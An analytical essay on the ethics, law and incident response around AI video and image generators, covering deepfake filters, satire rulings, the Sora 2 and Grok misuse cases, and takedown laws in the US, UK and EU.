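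The last defence is that a filter only needs to block most abuse, because no widely used technology is free of misuse and demanding a perfect filter would amount to banning video generators. On a large service, though, such a filter can still miss many prohibited requests. In the earlier example of a service with 17 million requests a day, a filter that caught 95% of the prohibited ones still let 850 through each day.

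The added-harm test partly helps the developer here. If four in five of the people who got past the filter would otherwise have made a similar video with another tool, the service adds 170 videos a day, not 850. But no developer knows this share, and it is probably lower for impulsive teenagers than for people who already run open models at home. De Ruiter's argument also makes it hard to justify the remaining harm by other users' convenience, since the developer helped to violate a right of each person shown.

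Whether a filter is good enough depends on what else the developer could have done. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it didn't let users upload photorealistic pictures of people. Refusing them all protects strangers better than any filter that judges uploads one by one. A developer that accepts such pictures needs a reason why the feature is worth the harm to people whose pictures get past the filter.

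### Free expression, satire and cheaper film-making

The added-harm test leaves out benefits, so a developer has to assess them separately. Some benefits go to people with few other options. As de Ruiter notes, the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* gave persecuted gay Russians artificial faces so that they could testify without being recognised. A malaria campaign had David Beckham appeal for action in nine languages. Film-makers can show a younger version of an actor in a flashback without paying for an expensive effects studio, which matters most to people who could never have afforded one, such as students and small producers.

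Benefits, like harms, should be judged by what the release adds. A fourth generator as good as the other three adds mainly competition and lower prices, but the first model to handle a neglected language may add a great deal.

A rule based only on the subject's objection would forbid most political satire. De Ruiter's other two considerations, deception and intent, favor allowing it. An obvious joke deceives few people, and its maker usually intends to comment on the politician's public conduct, whereas a sexual deepfake makes no such comment. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* treats consent as a key safeguard but accepts that some cases may justify doing without it, and political satire is a good candidate.

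American courts have been wary of laws that restrict political deepfakes. In 2024, California banned distributing materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy, sued the state. The law allowed parody only with a label, and he argued that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks to elections, but found that the law restricted far more than defamation and other falsehoods the state may punish, and that the usual remedy for false political speech is more speech.

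In August 2025, Mendez struck the law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. These rulings concerned elections and didn't affect laws against sexual deepfakes, which are justified by the harm to the person shown.

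The First Amendment limits governments, so a company can refuse to generate a video that California couldn't punish someone for making. Sora 2 refused text requests for living public figures who hadn't enrolled, which would have blocked a lot of lawful satire. That choice is defensible for one product, but if every leading developer made it, a few companies would control a form of political speech that courts have protected from government restriction.

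A hosted service could reduce the conflict by refusing sexual content and realistic false announcements that depict public figures, while allowing exaggerated scenes that carry a visible mark. The filter would wrongly block some requests and wrongly allow others, and satirists who depend on a deadpan style would lose the most. But it would restrict political speech less than a general ban on politicians' faces.

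### The Partnership on AI's code of practice

The best-known voluntary code for these decisions comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, news organisations and campaign groups. It published the code in February 2023 with ten initial supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC. The code sets separate duties for those who build the tools, those who make content with them, and distributors of that content. Its central principles are consent, disclosure and transparency, and it recognises satire, art and education as legitimate uses.

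Builders, including open-source developers and academic researchers as well as companies, should tell users what their tools can do, where they fail and what risks they carry. They should provide both visible ways to disclose that content is artificial, such as labels, and invisible ones, such as provenance metadata or hidden watermarks. They should do their best to build the invisible disclosures into the model, its training data and its output, and to make them durable and easy for others to check. They should also support research into what information companies ought to share, publish an acceptable-use policy and try to enforce it.

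These duties match the third and fifth steps of the added-harm test, which concern existing defences and how easy it is to add new ones. The code helps much less with the fourth step, because it doesn't require builders to estimate how much harm a release adds, and it sets no level of risk at which they must withhold a model. It also relies on disclosure more than the arguments about consent justify. A builder that marks every frame can still help a user make a sexual deepfake unless its policy forbids this and its filters work.

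Nobody can force supporters of the code to comply with it, but they publish case studies on how they have applied it, which outsiders can compare with independent tests. TikTok, for example, backed the code from the start, but in Indicator's first test it labelled only videos made with its own tool.

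## Responding to misuse after release

Even after months of testing, a developer can find within weeks of releasing a video generator that people are misusing it in ways the developer failed to prevent. This happened to OpenAI with Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025 and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with Grok a few months later. Both companies hosted their models, so they could have changed them overnight, but each took about two weeks to make its main changes.

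### The work after launch

On a hosted service, monitoring starts with the records of requests and outputs. Reviewers can check a random sample, which finds common misuse quickly but often misses rare misuse. If they watch 3,000 random clips and find nothing prohibited, the true share of prohibited clips could still be about 0.1%, or 17,000 clips a day on a service that makes 17 million. Reviewers therefore also need to check where misuse is more likely, such as requests that include a photograph of a person, or accounts whose requests the filters have recently refused.

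Victims often learn of a video before the developer does, because somebody sends it to them. They may never have used the service, so the reporting form has to work without an account. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, suggests in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that companies give each removal request a number and update victims on its progress.

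After a report, the developer should check for other videos to remove, since the same account may have made more from the same photograph. It can also use the request that got through to see which rule to tighten. It should save the evidence for the police before it deletes anything, and tell the public what went wrong and how many people were affected. Neither OpenAI nor xAI seems to have published such a count, so the figures below come from outsiders.

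### Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app where people could post their videos in a public feed. Living people were supposed to enrol before anyone could depict them, but the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't enrolled, found that users could generate his face and voice. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that the company had strengthened its protections.

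OpenAI introduced the opt-out for dead public figures on 16 October, when it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. It had also initially generated copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, then promised owners more control on 3 October. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), the company cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union. A private person without an estate, an agent or a union would have found it much harder to get a rule changed.

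On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The day before, it had published a post about using Sora safely, with stricter protections for videos of children and teenagers (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). OpenAI said it was closing Sora because it needed computing power and a narrower focus. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* adds that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI collapsed along with the app. The business reasons are believable, because a company closing a product over safety would hardly have announced new safeguards for it the day before.

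OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April, but businesses could still build on the generator through the developer interface until 24 September. Five months' notice was considerate towards paying customers, but a developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous can't leave it available for that long.

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, told Field that Sora's effects would outlast the app. In his view, Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure of what they see in their feeds, whether comedy or footage of the war with Iran. That uncertainty is hard to attribute to Sora alone, since Google and several Chinese companies were releasing similar models at the time.

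The complaint that victims got no redress is easier to check. OpenAI's closure notice, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, explains how users can export their videos and ask for refunds, but offers nothing to people who appear in somebody else's videos. OpenAI also plans to delete all data associated with people's use of Sora. This protects users' privacy, but if the deletion includes records of who made each video, a woman who finds a Sora deepfake of herself next year won't be able to trace its maker through OpenAI.

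### Grok

Grok is a chatbot built into X, Musk's social network. In December 2025, it began letting all users generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Users could tag Grok's account under someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress the person or put them in a bikini.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 41% of the 4.4 million images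 Grok posted in those nine days, a total the ABA Journal takes from a complaint against xAI.

The estimates differ partly because the Times figure covers only women, while CCDH also counted men and children and classed people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither number is a count of sexual deepfakes. CCDH didn't look at users' prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its total includes pictures of invented people and could include selfies that users asked Grok to alter. The Times figure is the safer one to quote for sexualised images, but the number that showed real people without their consent is unknown.

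CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children comes from only about 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the AI tool's mistakes add further uncertainty. CCDH's category is sexualised images that probably show children, and some may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although some commentators describe them all that way.

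Nobody seems to have published a similar count of sexualised videos from Grok. A lawsuit on behalf of minors covers both images and videos, according to *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026), a page by their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. The best available number is xAI's total of 1.245 billion clips of every kind in 30 days. If one in 10,000 showed a real person in a sexual scene, there would be about 125,000 such clips a month.

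On 9 January, xAI restricted image editing to paying users, which still let subscribers abuse the tool. Five days later, it announced a block for all users on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X* reports. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-made content on Grok.

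Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Both restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

### What regulators and courts have done about Grok

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom could therefore pursue X for spreading the images but not xAI for generating them.

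In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, it had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography that should have been behind an age check, a fault X then fixed. Ofcom still hasn't reached even a provisional finding on the Grok images, according to its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If it finds against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

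The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not decided the case by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents described by The Washington Post, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that size could have reviewed only a tiny share of Grok's output, but that would have been enough to see the problem.

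In the US, people shown in the images sued before any state did. On 2 January, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X. The next day, she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She became the lead plaintiff in a class action that began in California on 23 January (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*).

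Much of the argument since then has been about procedure. xAI has asked a judge in San José to pause a proposed class action by four people and move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that in July a California judge refused to make a group of women reveal their names to continue their case. That month, a New York judge declined to delay the transfer of another woman's suit to Texas. A victim already humiliated in public by Grok's output may drop her case if she has to sue under her own name in a distant court.

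Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI) and SpaceX's AI subsidiary on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general argues that for these companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The subsidiary replied that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also blames individual users in court, and in July it sued one in South Carolina. xAI has lost an early attempt to stop a Minnesota law against nudification tools, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*, but the court has yet to rule on whether the law is constitutional.

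### How the two responses compare

OpenAI and xAI were about equally slow to respond. OpenAI paused videos of King 16 days after Sora 2's launch, and xAI blocked Grok from undressing real people in images 16 days after the start of the period that CCDH studied. Grok caused more harm in the meantime. Sora 2 refused most requests for living people from the first day, so the gaps in its safeguards were narrow. CCDH estimated that Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute, so each day of delay added roughly 270,000.

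Estates, a union and rights holders got OpenAI to change its rules. They had leverage because OpenAI wanted licensing deals with Hollywood. xAI faced regulators and governments. It set its first limit on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that official pressure helped, but public outcry and the threat of lawsuits came at the same time, and nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the three.

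Neither company could retrieve the copies users had saved. OpenAI stopped showing the Sora feed, but copies on other sites remain. X was better placed to remove the images because Grok had posted them from one account on a network the same group owned, so the company could have found them all. Even so, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of minors in its sample remained accessible on X after the new limits, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

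### Legal duties to remove sexual deepfakes

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that these platforms must also remove duplicates, but the Act's wording is "known identical copies", which could exclude cropped or compressed versions.

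The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and a website for complaints. It has since sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they seemed to have no way for victims to request removal. The letters are not formal findings, but they show that the FTC considers some generators to be platforms under the Act, so a developer whose app has a public feed, as Sora's did, should assume that the duty applies.

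| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit after a report | 48 hours | 48 hours | No fixed limit, but platforms must act in a "timely" way |
| Other copies | Remove known identical copies | Detect known images when someone uploads them | No general duty to search |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover |
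| Protection against false reports | No appeal process in the Act | Users can complain about removals | Appeals, and suspension of people who often send baseless reports |

The UK's 48-hour limit is newer than the American one, and Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on how platforms should meet it. Since 30 September, Ofcom has also expected platforms to use hash matching or prove that another method works as well (Ofcom, 2026). With hash matching, a victim uses a tool such as StopNCII.org to create a fingerprint of an image on their own device, and platforms compare uploads with the fingerprint without needing to see the original. This can stop a clip from spreading to a second site, but it can't catch a newly generated clip of the same person, which has a different fingerprint.

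Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned the tools themselves, prohibiting systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. General-purpose generators have to comply too. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers can't put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such material. Generators already on sale before August also had until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-readable way.

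All these removal rules cover only intimate images. A shopkeeper whose face appears in a fake video of a racist rant has to rely on defamation law or the platform's own policies, which rarely get the video removed within 48 hours.

### Whether removal works

Nobody seems to have published an audit of the 48-hour rule in the six months since the FTC began enforcing it. The best earlier test is from 2024, when University of Michigan researchers posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. This is a good argument for a legal deadline, because copyright law already gave platforms a legal reason to act on reports, while X's nudity policy did not. However, the study covered only one platform and predates the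 Act.

The early evidence on the EU's ban is discouraging. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too soon to judge a law, but the operators had months of warning. Repeating the December count in spring 2027 would show whether the ban has changed anything.

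### The objection about false claims

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that a short deadline with large fines invites false reports. A politician could claim that embarrassing footage is an intimate deepfake, or a rival could report a performer's lawful adult videos. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps a video, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. If a platform thinks a request has only a 2% chance of being valid and expects the FTC to pursue every mistake, refusing the request would cost it about $1,060 on average, far more than almost any single post earns.

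The objection is strongest for adult performers and for news footage that contains nudity. It is weaker for ordinary political clips, because the Act covers only intimate images and a reviewer can see in seconds that a clip of a speech is not one. Smaller platforms that automate removals, however, may take a clip down without anyone checking it. There are no published figures on how often people file false reports under the Act.

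The EU's rules are a sensible model for handling removal requests. Platforms must explain removals, let users appeal, and suspend people who repeatedly send baseless reports. A developer can voluntarily adopt the same safeguards without slowing valid requests, for example by hiding the video immediately and then letting its maker contest the decision.

### When to restrict or withdraw a model

A developer should decide before launch what would make it switch off a feature, because download figures could influence the decision afterwards. One confirmed sexual deepfake of a real person should be enough if reviewers can reproduce it with an ordinary request. The developer should disable the feature responsible, usually the use of uploaded photographs, on the same day and restore it only once new test requests fail to produce such deepfakes.

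The share of bad output in a random sample is another sign. At Grok's rate of 41% to 65%, a reviewer who looked at just twenty images would have expected to see eight to thirteen sexualised ones. Other signs take longer to appear, such as users getting around each fix within days, or reports arriving faster than staff can handle them within 48 hours. In either case, the developer should reduce the number of users or suspend the feature until its staff can keep up. Limiting a dangerous feature to paying customers, as xAI did, reduces the volume of abuse but does not help the remaining victims.

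For fabricated news, a developer could track how often clips from its generator appear in fact-checks and restrict realistic videos of officials for a few weeks around an election or during a war. The case for withdrawing the whole product is weaker here, because most misleading video is real footage with a false caption.

Withdrawing a model entirely makes sense when the harm comes from its central ability, or when the company can't or won't pay for enough people to monitor it. Even then, withdrawal doesn't prevent misuse that moves to another tool, and people who lost Sora could go to Kling or Seedance. Grok was unusual because users could edit any of millions of strangers' photographs by replying to a post, and few rivals offered anything as convenient, so disabling its editing tool would have prevented much more misuse.

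None of this works for models with open weights. OpenAI could end every business customer's access to Sora on one day in September 2026, but Alibaba couldn't do the same with Wan because the copies are on other people's computers. The developer of an open model can delete the official download, ask model-sharing sites to remove abusive versions and publish a safer successor, but users don't have to switch. The developer also has no records of requests, so it will probably learn about misuse from victims or the press. Before publishing an open model, the developer therefore has to run the tests that would lead a host to switch off a feature.
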